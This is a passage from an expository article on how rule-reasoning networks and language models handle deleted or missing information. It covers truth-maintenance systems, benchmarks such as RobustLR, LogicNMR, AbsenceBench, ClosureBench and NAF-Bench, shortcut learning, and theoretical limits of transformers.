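A trace finds sentences that might affect the conclusion, including some that turn out not to. For example, the trace for the glowing bulb includes "The circuit has a switch", though deleting that sentence changes nothing. To find the effect of a deletion, the system reconsiders every statement whose recorded support leads back to the deleted sentence and looks for other valid reasons for that statement.

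This also reveals redundant blockers one at a time. Suppose Ann has a fine and an overdue book, and only the fine is recorded as the reason for her suspension. When the fine is deleted, the system finds that the overdue book also justifies the suspension, so she stays suspended and the book becomes the recorded reason. Deleting the fact that the book is overdue then lets her borrow.

According to Beck, Doyle gave no explicit way to delete a rule. One can imitate deletion by giving each rule the extra condition "this rule is not withdrawn". Adding the fact that the rule is withdrawn then has the effect of deleting it. But restoring the rule requires a new copy with a new condition, so the theory keeps growing. Beck's procedure removes the rule directly. If the rule was not the recorded reason for its conclusion, nothing else needs to change. Otherwise the procedure reconsiders the conclusion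 and everything that depends on it.

The system also uses the records when it derives a contradiction, to trace it back to the assumptions behind it. It then adds a reason to believe a statement that had to be out (not believed) for one of those assumptions to hold. That assumption loses its support without the system deleting anything.

Doyle also saw that beliefs must not support themselves. In his example, a program that believes *x* + *y* = 4 can derive *y* = 3 from *x* = 1, or *x* = 1 from *y* = 3. If the program once had separate grounds for *x* = 1 and later for *y* = 3, but has lost both, a system that didn't check for circular support would keep each belief because of the other. Doyle's system requires a non-circular chain of reasons for each belief, so it drops both.

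Ten years before stable models were defined, Doyle described the other two kinds of loop discussed above. Two statements that each require the other to be out, like the front-desk rules, leave a choice about which to believe. A statement that requires itself to be out, like the rule about the catalogue, has no consistent status. Doyle regarded such statements as programming errors, usually made by people who confused "out" with "false". Charles Elkan later proved that the sets of beliefs the system should accept are the stable models of the corresponding rules. Beck shows that the updating procedure does not always reach a stable model. Given "*x* if not *x*", it accepts *x* as its own support, and on some other loops it never finishes.

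### Later tests of edited theories

A RuleTaker network doesn't record the reasons for its answers, so later researchers continued to test such networks by changing the theory and comparing the answers. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022) makes small edits to rules and facts. *LogicNMR* (Xiu, Xiao and Liu, 2022) adds facts, including exceptions to rules. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) deletes rules. The tests also differ in which changes of answer they check and how they score success.

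| Test | Change to the theory | Correct effect on the answer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker removal test | Delete one fact or rule | True to false, or none | Each deletion separately |
| RobustLR | Rewrite a rule; add or negate facts | Changes among true, false and unknown, or none | Weighted F1 for each theory and its edits |
| LogicNMR | Add facts, including exceptions | Conclusions gained, or withdrawn to unknown | Accuracy by number of added facts |
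| Essential-rule deletion | Delete a rule the proof needs | True to false | All answers about a theory must be right |

#### RobustLR

In one of RobustLR's original theories, Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so "Erin is kind" is true. If the condition becomes "tall and round", the answer changes to unknown, and adding "Charlie is round" makes it true again. If the condition becomes "tall or round", the answer stays true. Other edits put a "not" into the rule's condition or its conclusion. When the original answer is false, reversing the rule's conclusion can change the answer to true.

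None of the edits is a plain deletion. One could not have made a false answer true in this benchmark, because Sanyal and colleagues use the open-world assumption and explicit negation, so inference is monotonic, as in ProofWriter's open-world data.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number. Sanyal and colleagues calculated it for each of the three labels, weighted the results by how often each label was the correct answer, and averaged over theories. A RoBERTa network trained on rules with "and", "or" and "not" scored 1.00 on test questions like those in its training data, but only 0.47 on the edited theories. T5 with 11 billion parameters reached 0.61, and three computer science graduates averaged 0.88 on a sample.

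Much of the difficulty these networks have with negation seems to lie in detecting that an answer has lost its support. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that negation is the hardest of the three operators for the networks, but RoBERTa also did badly on edits that add "and" when the correct label was "unknown", scoring 0.28, compared with 0.89 for "true" and 0.88 for "false". When they trained and tested RoBERTa without any "unknown" questions, its score on the negation edits rose from 0.37 to 0.90, higher than for "and" (0.83) or "or" (0.77). After deletions, the RuleTaker network also made most of its mistakes on answers that had lost their support.

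#### LogicNMR

LogicNMR tests non-monotonic inference with rules such as "If someone is dynamic then he is cute, unless he is petite." Each theory starts with twelve such rules and one or two facts, then receives five more facts one at a time. Some of these meet a rule's condition and allow new conclusions, while others, such as "he is petite", are exceptions that invalidate an earlier one. A conventional solver supplies the correct answers, which are divided equally among true, false and unknown.

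Adding an exception is the reverse of deleting a blocking sentence, so the additions could be run backwards as a deletion test. But Xiu and colleagues pair each addition with its own question, so their accuracy figures do not show whether a network would restore a particular conclusion once the exception was gone. Xiu and colleagues also exclude theories in which one rule's conclusion is an exception to another rule. Every exception is a stated fact, so the benchmark has nothing like the disputed fine, which matters only because it prevents a suspension.

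RoBERTa answered 99.6% of the LogicNMR questions correctly after one added fact and 96.3% after five, when its training examples had the same number of additions. Its accuracy fell to 53.2% when it trained with one added fact and was tested with five, and to 57.5% when it trained with five and was tested with one. Guessing would give about 33%. The 57.5% score is the LogicNMR result most relevant to deletion, because the test theories have four fewer added facts than the training theories. But it does not separate missing exceptions from other missing facts.

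#### Deleting an essential rule

The theories in *Conflict-Aware Fusion* follow a single pattern. Anne is green or blue, and either colour makes her cold. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. Young people are also cold, but that rule adds no new conclusions. The four questions are whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice, and with the complete theory all four answers are true.

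Bao and colleagues tested BERT, an encoder like RoBERTa, and two small language models, Qwen2 and TinyLlama. All three scored 1.00 on the complete theories, and again after the deletion of a redundant rule. After the deletion of an essential rule, BERT scored 0.295 and the other two scored 0.25. (The training method proposed in the same paper brings this score back to 1.00.)

This drop is much larger than the one in the removal test, but the scoring is much stricter. A theory counts as correct only if every answer about it is right. If the rule that young people are nice is missing, only the last of the four answers changes, so a model that repeats its old answers gets three out of four right and still scores zero for that theory. A score of 0.25 therefore shows that these models often fail to update all their answers, not that they got three quarters of the questions wrong.

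The paper also gives GPT-4o a score of 0.818 after essential deletions, slightly above its 0.789 on complete theories. These figures are probably shares of individual questions, since GPT-4o's score on a related test is explicitly a share of 800 questions. If so, they are not comparable with 0.25.

Some of the correct answers hold only under the closed-world assumption. Bao and colleagues translated a sample of the questions into Lean, a proof checker that uses classical logic. For theories with an essential rule missing, Lean confirmed all 22 of the true answers but none of the 20 false ones. The statements judged false could no longer be proved, but nothing in the theories contradicted them. None of the rules contains a "not", so deleting a rule could not have made any of the four statements true.

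#### Tests from 2026

Several tests from August 2026 also remove or alter information. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes examples from linguistic puzzles and reports only modest changes in scores, largely because many of the deleted examples were redundant. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) removes conditions until a problem has no direct answer. One problem asks how many contest questions a student answered correctly, but no longer gives the points for right and wrong answers. The sample response invents the points and returns a number. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) finds that models reliably refuse questions with essential information missing, but not questions with an impossible premise. In these last two tests, the edits make answerable questions unanswerable. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) counts how often edits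 change whether a model is right, but its edits preserve the meaning, so a perfect model would never change its answer.

Two literature searches found no study that counts how often a model correctly changes its answer from false to true after a sentence is deleted. The removal test by Clark and colleagues recorded ten false-to-true changes after critical sentences were deleted, but all ten are mistakes because the theories don't contain "not".

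## Why is a missing sentence hard for a neural network to reason from?

Researchers have proposed several reasons, some better supported than others. Experiments show that networks trained on logic puzzles rely on statistical shortcuts, and that language models overlook deleted text far more often than added text. Other proposed reasons are the extra checking a failed proof requires, gaps in the training data, and conflict with the ordinary meaning of the text, but it is less certain that these cause many errors. Networks answer many closed-world questions containing "not" almost perfectly, so none of these obstacles makes the task impossible.

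### A failure takes more checking than a proof

Suppose the library suspends people on any of three grounds: an undisputed fine, an overdue book, or a damaged book they have not paid for. One rule whose conditions all hold is enough to show that Ann is suspended, but showing that she is not suspended requires checking every rule and finding a failed condition in each. Deleting a blocking sentence replaces the easier task with the harder one. Once the overdue book is gone from the records, Ann may borrow only if neither of the other two grounds applies.

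A "not" inside a rule swaps the two demands. The rule about fines has the condition "not disputed", so showing that this condition fails requires proving that Ann has disputed the fine. If "disputed" had its own rules containing further "not"s, the demands would swap again at each nested "not".

A small count shows the effect. Suppose every statement has four rules with two conditions each, down to a bottom level of facts that the theory either lists or omits, and no statement appears twice. Let *P*(*d*) be the number of bottom-level facts one must check to confirm that a statement *d* levels up is true, and *F*(*d*) the number to confirm that it is false, with *P*(0) = *F*(0) = 1. Without any "not", a proof needs both conditions of one rule and a failure needs one condition from each of four:

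*P*(*d*) = 2*P*(*d* − 1) and *F*(*d*) = 4*F*(*d* − 1)

If every condition has a "not", the two depend on each other:

*P*(*d*) = 2*F*(*d* − 1) and *F*(*d*) = 4*P*(*d* − 1)

| Levels | Proof, no "not" | Failure, no "not" | Proof, all "not" | Failure, all "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 64 | 64 |

Nested "not"s therefore make proofs harder and failures easier. If a network does poorly on failures in theories without "not", it should also do poorly on true answers when "not"s are nested.

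The arithmetic is certain, but its relevance to neural networks is conjecture. A conventional program can avoid the asymmetry through forward chaining, which *Tensor Logic* (2025) describes as applying the rules to the known facts until they yield nothing new. This takes the same work whether the answer is true or false. Layered evaluation does forward chaining one layer at a time. A network that worked this way would have no special difficulty with statements that cannot be proved. RuleTaker's theories also have at most nine rules, so the counts in the lower rows of the table could not arise there.

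Published scores by depth cannot settle the matter, because depth measures how far one has to look along a branch, not how many rules one has to exclude. Clark and colleagues label an unproved statement with the depth of the shallowest branch at which its proof fails, or the deepest of these if several proofs fail.

### A gap has no words in it

Another proposed reason concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of a text. (RoBERTa, T5 and today's language models are all transformers.) At each position, the network computes a weighted average over other positions, with weights that add up to one and can be large for relevant words. A deleted sentence has no position, so the network cannot give it any weight.

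*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 14 language models notice deletions. Each model received a poem, a number sequence or a proposed change to computer code, along with a copy that had about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and had to list what was missing. A simple program could do this by comparing the two versions. The best model, Gemini-2.5-flash with step-by-step reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model exceeded 40% on the code changes.

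Three of the models also tried the reverse task, finding lines from the Harry Potter books inserted into the documents. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. For missing lines of poetry, the same three had scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2%. This gap is well established for the early-2025 models that Fu and colleagues tested.

The attention-based explanation is less certain. To test it, Fu and colleagues put the marker "missing line" wherever they had removed something, which gave the model a position to attend to.

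| Model | Average F1 without markers | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

The improvement fits the hypothesis, but a marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help any reader, including one without attention layers. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis.

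The same weakness appears when the missing information is a fact rather than a line of text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked language models to check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They compared the scores a model gave to a correct note and a copy with one error. Guessing would score the faulty copy lower half the time. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models scored the faulty copy lower 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% when it was an omission.

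The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With this checklist, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the eight original scoring methods. It still missed most omissions, but the improvement suggests that checking whether anything is missing is harder than checking whether a particular fact is present.

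Questions under negation as failure are mostly of the easier kind. The rule "A circuit that does not have a switch is complete" contains the words "have a switch", so the network has a specific fact to look for. It does not have to compare the theory with an earlier version or notice a deleted sentence. Poor scores on AbsenceBench therefore do not imply poor scores on rules with "not". The two tasks are most alike when the network has to work out which of many possible facts would have affected the conclusion.

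#### Absence can act through competition

Attention can also respond to an absence that nothing marks. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of words that strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one of their illustrations, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" makes "English" a more likely next word, but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" makes it less likely.

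This works like a default rule with an exception. Since the attention weights add up to one, a word that attracts a large weight leaves less for the others. Removing the exceptional word frees that weight, so the default can take effect. Friedman and colleagues found such exceptions for over a quarter of the patterns they examined in the first layer alone, and the patterns tended to be weaker in texts that contained the exceptional word.

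Attention can therefore implement a simple form of "unless", but in these examples the exception is a word in the text. In the library example, the exception may be a suspension that no sentence mentions, so the network would have to derive it first.

#### The word "not" itself

Some errors may come from the word "not" rather than from missing information. *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners* (Sullivan, 2024) tested models that classify whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The test put "it is not true that" in front of the second sentence one or more times. An even number of these phrases cancels out, while an odd number swaps implication and contradiction. Before extra training, the models scored about 80% with an even number and about 34% with an odd number, which is roughly chance. They mostly answered as if the phrase were absent.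 After training on a few repetitions, most models handled those but did much worse on longer chains.

More recent models also have trouble with an explicit "not". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases, depending on the model. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

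These results concern negated statements and questions, not failure to prove. In the RuleTaker tests, at least, the wording of the negation mattered little. Clark and colleagues wrote one version of the bird puzzle with "cannot fly" and another with "is not flying", to make the "not" more explicit. The networks trained on reasoning solved both almost perfectly.

### Shortcuts that predict the answer

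The RuleTaker network trained only on lookup questions could treat every unstated positive statement as false, and this worked on its training data. That rule can go wrong when questions require more reasoning, and the network scored only 11.2% on the deepest ones.

The network appears to score this low because it learned two labels from the training data, "false" for unstated facts and "true" for their negations. When a conclusion takes five rules to prove, the network answers "false" to the conclusion and "true" to its negation, so it gets both wrong. The way Clark and colleagues built the dataset implies that about five in six questions at depth 5 are either provable statements or the negations of such statements. A network that answered "false" to all of these would be right about half the time.

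This shortcut gives the right answer when a deletion works by the direct route, but not when it works by the indirect route. If someone deletes the 9:00 train from the departures board, the network would correctly answer that there is no 9:00 train. But it would also wrongly deny that a bus leaves at 9:00, because the board doesn't mention one.

#### Counting rules instead of applying them

Training on deeper questions removes that shortcut but can leave subtler ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on theories without "not", in which a statement is true if the facts and rules prove it and false otherwise. They generated the theories in two ways. In the rules-first method, they drew facts and rules at random, then worked out the answers. In the answers-first method, they first chose which statements were true, then drew facts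 and rules that fit. Either method can produce any theory in the test, and the correct way to answer is the same for both.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

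BERT did well on new theories from the same source as its training data and much worse on theories from the other source. Training on a mixture of both did not fix this. When Zhang and colleagues altered the answers-first method to produce more alternative proofs, the accuracy of the network trained on the mixture fell to 55.2% at depth 6. The extra rules may have made the search harder, but the change in the data could also have disrupted a shortcut the network had learned.

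One such shortcut is the number of rules. Because inference in these theories is monotonic, theories with more rules tend to have more true answers. Of the rules-first examples with 80 rules, 92.7% had the answer "true". Combining several features predicts the answer even better. Among examples with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, 99.1% had the answer "true".

BERT used the number of rules as a clue to the answer. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the training data so that this number no longer predicted the answer for theories of up to 80 rules, accuracy on answers-first theories at depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Balancing several clues at once quickly becomes impractical, because removing one combination of three clues would require generating at least 55.6 times as much data.

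#### Why the shortcut fails with "not"

Once rules contain "not", the argument that a conclusion is more likely to be true when the theory has more sentences no longer holds. Suppose Ann has no disputed fines, so the only possible facts are that she is a member and that she owes a fine. With neither fact, she cannot borrow. With only one, she can borrow if that fact is her membership, but not if it is the fine. With both, she is suspended and cannot borrow. As the number of facts grows from zero to two, the share of cases in which she can borrow goes from zero to one half and back to zero.

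By the sign rule, adding sentences whose paths to the question all contain an odd number of negations can only lower the chance of a true answer. A network that relied on the number of sentences would also be misled when a blocking sentence was deleted, because it would rate the conclusion as slightly less likely in a smaller theory. Removing one sentence out of 19 would hardly change the count, though, so the network would probably keep its old answer.

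Zhang and colleagues did not test theories with "not", so it is a conjecture that RuleTaker networks use this shortcut on them. Only a fifth of the conditions in RuleTaker's theories with negation are negative, so more rules may still make a positive statement more likely to be true on average. Training would then reinforce the shortcut, even though it can give the wrong answer when a single sentence is deleted.

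### Gaps in the training data

Electricity4 has the most complicated rules of the four hand-written circuit sets, and more training on deep questions made the networks worse at it.

| Deepest questions in training | Accuracy on Electricity4 (%) |
|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 91.9 |
| Depth 1 | 97.5 |
| Depth 2 | 93.6 |
| Depth 3 | 86.0 |
| Depth 5 | 76.7 |

On 4,224 questions, this amounts to about 106 mistakes for the network trained to depth 1 and 984 for the one trained to depth 5.

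Clark and colleagues found that almost all the mistakes of the more deeply trained networks were on questions about the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were not met, where the correct answer was "false". Many of these conclusions also had a different subject from the rule's conditions. For example, under one rule, a light bulb glows if a current runs through it. The subject changes from the current in the condition to the bulb in the conclusion. If the battery is flat, no current runs and the bulb is dark, but a network that makes this mistake answers that it glows.

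Unmet conclusions of this form were very rare in the training data because of how the generator built rules and chose questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that this rarity may have caused the mistakes. They did not report retraining a network with more of these examples, which would have tested the explanation.

The 97.5% score does not show that less training produces better reasoning. The lookup-only network scored 91.9%, so a network can answer most Electricity4 questions correctly without applying any rule. A network that rarely applies several rules in a row will rarely conclude wrongly that the bulb glows. On Electricity2, where a tendency to answer "false" helps less, the network trained to depth 1 scored 80.0%, while the one trained to depth 5 scored 98.3%.

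This kind of mistake is serious when a fact is deleted. If removing a fact about the battery leaves a rule's conditions unmet, the network has to stop drawing the rule's conclusion. A network with high average accuracy on random theories may still fail to do this for some forms of rule.

### Conflict with ordinary reading

People do not usually read a written rule under the closed-world assumption. Someone who reads only that a car without gas is not working would conclude nothing about whether the car works, whereas in RuleTaker it follows that the car is not working. If the theory also contained "My car has gas", deleting that sentence would create the conclusion "My car is not working" under negation as failure. Most readers would instead no longer know whether the car had gas.

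Clark and colleagues contrast their task with natural language inference, where the right answer is what a person would typically infer from a text. They want a system to fill obvious gaps from general knowledge and also to draw only conclusions that the text justifies, and they note that these aims conflict.

RuleTaker does not seem to have kept the ordinary reading of a missing sentence, even though it was first trained on ordinary text. In the car example, it follows the closed-world convention even though the result is unnatural. In a few informal trials, Clark and colleagues also gave it theories that contradicted general knowledge. It concluded that plastic nails do not conduct electricity, then changed its answer when they added the statement that plastic is a metal. Its later training had evidently taught it to put the theory before what people normally assume. A conflict with the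 ordinary reading is more likely to matter for models that receive only an instruction and no such training.

### What a transformer can compute

The strongest evidence that a neural network can reason from a missing sentence is a BERT network whose weights Zhang and colleagues set by hand. They showed that with *n* layers, it can answer every question in their test that needs at most *n* − 2 steps of reasoning. The first layer organizes the text, and each later layer applies the rules once and marks the statements that this proves. If the statement in question is unmarked at the end, the answer is "false". With 12 layers, the network answered every question up to depth 10 correctly. BERT can therefore represent the failure of a proof, but ordinary training did not lead it to this solution.

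The near-perfect scores of trained networks on theories with "not" point the same way. Even if all the mistakes of the RuleTaker network trained to depth 5 had been in the half of the data that allowed "not", it would have been right on 98.4% of the questions there. (This average may still hide errors on rules whose "not" condition fails.)

#### One pass through the network

Each layer of the hand-built network performs one step, so its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can perform. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the mathematics of such limits. Researchers treat a transformer as a circuit with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Under realistic limits on numerical precision, a transformer that must answer without writing anything down first can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems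 that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates compute "and", "or", "not" and majority votes.

Even simple rules seem to go beyond this. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) points out that if every rule has just one condition, answering a question amounts to finding a path of arrows from the facts to the question. Rules with several conditions are harder still, because a rule applies only once all its conditions have been proved. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) conclude that, under standard conjectures about complexity, a transformer cannot solve either problem in a single pass for inputs of every size. The result needs these conjectures because nobody has proved that the problems lie outside TC⁰.

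| Type of theory | Single pass | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| One condition per rule, no "not" | Too hard, if TC⁰ ≠ NL | A quadratic number is enough |
| Several conditions, no "not" | Too hard, if TC⁰ ≠ P | A polynomial number is enough |
| Stratified, with "not" | Too hard, if TC⁰ ≠ P | A polynomial number is enough |

(P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NL is a class within it that includes path-finding. The last row follows from the second, because stratified theories include those without "not" and layered evaluation takes linear time.)

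These limits do not explain why a missing sentence would be harder to reason from than a present one. Reversing the sign of RuleTaker's final number would turn a network that recognises provable statements into one that recognises unprovable ones, and both networks could handle the same theories. A "not" inside a rule does make the task harder, because the network has to finish one layer of the theory before it can rely on a statement in that layer being unprovable. But the theories in the RuleTaker data are small and shallow enough that the limit on a single pass probably accounts for few of the errors.

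#### Working in steps

A language model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which researchers call a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They also proved that an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of steps can grow polynomially. Those problems include layered evaluation, so some transformer can evaluate every stratified theory this way.

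The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Experiments suggest that reasoning in steps helps, though by varying amounts. ProofWriter did better on the birds and circuits when it added one conclusion at a time. In AbsenceBench, step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini-2.5-flash from 85.2% to 95.4% on number sequences but only from 26.2% to 30.9% on code.

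## Do current language models follow a stated rule for missing information?

Some current language models follow a stated rule for missing information almost perfectly, while others follow it only part of the time. In a September 2026 test that told models how to read "not", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly. Smaller and older models did much worse on the same questions. In a separate test of the open-world and closed-world assumptions, several models often answered "unknown" when the prompt made "false" the correct answer.

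### One set of facts under three conventions

A user can tell a language model to treat missing facts as false. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) tested whether models comply. They wrote 320 short scenarios and asked about each one three times, changing only the convention for missing information. The three conventions were the open-world assumption, the closed-world assumption and the local closed-world assumption (LCWA), which treats missing facts as false only for predicates (properties and relations) declared complete. For example, a departures board might be declared complete for trains but not for buses. If it lists neither at 9:00, there is no 9:00 train, but there may be a 9:00 bus.

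One scenario is about a piece of software called Service F. Its theory has one fact and one rule:

- Service F passed unit tests.
- If a service passed unit tests and has deployment approval, it may deploy to production.

The question is whether Service F may deploy to production (go live for its users). The theory contains nothing about approval for Service F, so the rule does not apply.

| Convention in the prompt | Complete predicates | Correct answer |
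|---|---|---|
| Open world | None | Unknown |
| Closed world | All | False |
| Local closed world | "has deployment approval", "may deploy" | False |

ClosureBench assigns the correct answer in three steps. A statement is true if the facts and rules prove it. If they don't, it is false if the theory explicitly denies it. If neither holds, the answer depends on the convention. Under the local assumption, it depends only on whether the predicate in the question is complete. If "has deployment approval" were the only complete predicate, Service F would have no approval, but whether it may deploy would still be unknown, because there might be another way to get permission. Clark's completion would make the answer false here, because it treats the rule as the full definition of who may deploy.

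The prompt explains these steps, names the convention and lists the complete predicates, so the model doesn't have to guess what the questioner wants.

If the theory had also contained "Service F has deployment approval", the service could deploy under all three conventions. Deleting that fact would change the answer to unknown in the open world and to false in the other two, where "Service F may not deploy" would be a new conclusion, reached by the direct route. The indirect route cannot occur in ClosureBench because none of its rules has a "not" among its conditions, so a model could get a perfect score without having to infer that a bus leaves because there is no train.

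### How a high score hides failures

In 128 of the 320 scenarios, the theory either proves the queried statement or explicitly negates it, so the convention makes no difference. The answer depends on the convention only in the other 192. In half of these, the predicate in the question is complete under the local assumption.

A model that ignores the convention and answers "unknown" about everything missing would get all 384 questions about the first group right, along with the 192 open-world questions about the second group and half of the 192 local ones. That is 672 of 960, or 70%. But it would not get all three versions right for any of the 192 scenarios. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also report the share of scenarios for which a model gets all three versions right, which the table calls the all-variants score. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

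| Model | All questions | All-variants score | Local, predicate complete | Local, predicate not complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 52.4 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 100 |

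(The paper also credits a fixed strategy with 90% overall and an all-variants score of zero. Both figures cannot be right, because one mistake in each of the 192 scenarios limits the overall score to 80%. A model that followed the open-world and closed-world instructions perfectly but treated every local question as open-world would score 90%, with an all-variants score of 50%.)

The local assumption is the hardest of the three. It requires a model to check whether the predicate in the question is on the list before deciding how to treat a missing statement, while the other two let it treat all missing statements the same way. Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium answered every question about unlisted predicates correctly, but they got between 38% and 50% of the questions about listed predicates wrong, often by answering "unknown".

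Almost all of Mistral Medium's mistakes were of this kind, about 41 out of 42 per run. It can answer "false" when told that everything is complete, so its difficulty seems to be applying that convention to only some predicates. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small made mistakes in both directions.

Llama 4 Maverick nearly solves the benchmark, so the questions are unlikely to be unclear or wrongly labelled. Belardinelli and colleagues do not explain why it did so much better than Scout, which belongs to the same family and came last. When they repeated the test at a setting that makes a model's output more random, Maverick's all-variants score hardly changed, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 77.4% to 61.1%. They did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

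### When a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

In one extension of ClosureBench, the model acts as an agent that handles deployment requests. It should approve a request if the statement is true, refuse it if the statement is false, and ask for more information if the statement is unknown. For Service F, it should ask for more information under the open-world convention and refuse under the other two.

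When the convention called for a refusal, the two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information in 21–23% of cases. Mistral Small did so in 39% and Llama 4 Scout in 46%, while Maverick never did. The records in these cases were complete, so the models already had enough information to refuse.

Another extension splits the evidence between two sources, one complete for certain predicates and the other partial. In 30% of the relevant cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated a gap in the partial source as proof that something was false. Mistral Medium never did this, but in 29% of cases it failed to draw a negative conclusion from the complete source.

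A third extension changes the list of complete predicates during a conversation. At first no predicate is complete, then all of them are, and finally only some. In half of the 100 conversations, the final list still includes the predicate the question asks about, so the answer should stay "false". The models nearly always changed their answers when they should have, but some also went back to "unknown" when the predicate was still on the list. Scout did this 97% of the time, Mistral Small 79% and Mistral Medium 33%.

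The statement that a predicate is complete is a premise, so the last turn of these conversations is a kind of deletion test. Removing such a premise here can only change "false" to "unknown" and cannot create a conclusion. Scout's usual mistake was to drop a conclusion whose supporting premise was still in place.

### Four readings of "not"

NAF-Bench, which Bao and colleagues introduced in *Not What You Meant*, includes rules with "not". Conventional programs computed the answer for each of its 120 theories under four readings: SLDNF, the well-founded semantics, and credulous and skeptical reasoning with stable models. Each language model answered every question once with each reading named and once with none named.

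The theories fall into four groups of thirty. In the first, the answer does not depend on any loop through "not", and all four readings agree. The second resembles the library example that asks whether Eve is at the front desk after deleting the fact that Frank is there. The third resembles asking whether the library is open when either Eve or Frank is enough to open it. Each theory in the fourth, like the librarian's catalogue, has a loop with an odd number of "not"s and therefore has no stable model.

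| Theory | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Like "Eve is at the desk" | Yes | No | Undefined | Never ends |
| Like "The library is open" | Yes | Yes | Undefined | Never ends |
| Like the catalogue | No | Yes | Undefined | Never ends |

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt named a reading. The last column shows how often a model's answer changed when Bao and colleagues put each theory's rules in four different orders, which should make no difference.

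| Model | Credulous | Skeptical | Well-founded | SLDNF | Answer changed with rule order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 | 67 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 | 64 |

The first three are frontier models in the study's terms. The other three have openly available weights.

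o4-mini's main weakness was the value "undefined". In one published response, it correctly found that the statements in a loop were undefined, but then treated a statement that depended on them as false and answered "no". This mistake could be more serious in a theory with further "not"s. A rule with the condition "not *p*" applies if *p* is false, but its conclusion is at best undefined if *p* is undefined. Treating an undefined statement as false can therefore produce a positive conclusion that the well-founded semantics does not support.

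The perfect scores come from theories of one fixed size, with nothing deleted. A deletion test uses a theory before and after a deletion, so a model that evaluated every theory correctly would pass, but high accuracy on separate theories does not guarantee a pass. The RuleTaker network was nearly perfect on complete theories but much less accurate once a critical sentence was removed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may well do better, but NAF-Bench did not test this.

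*Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on theories with "not". The language models did fairly well at deciding whether a statement holds and at checking a proposed stable model, but struggled to produce a stable model themselves. The later NAF-Bench doesn't test that last task, since each of its questions is about a single statement.

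### Where the open-weight models went wrong

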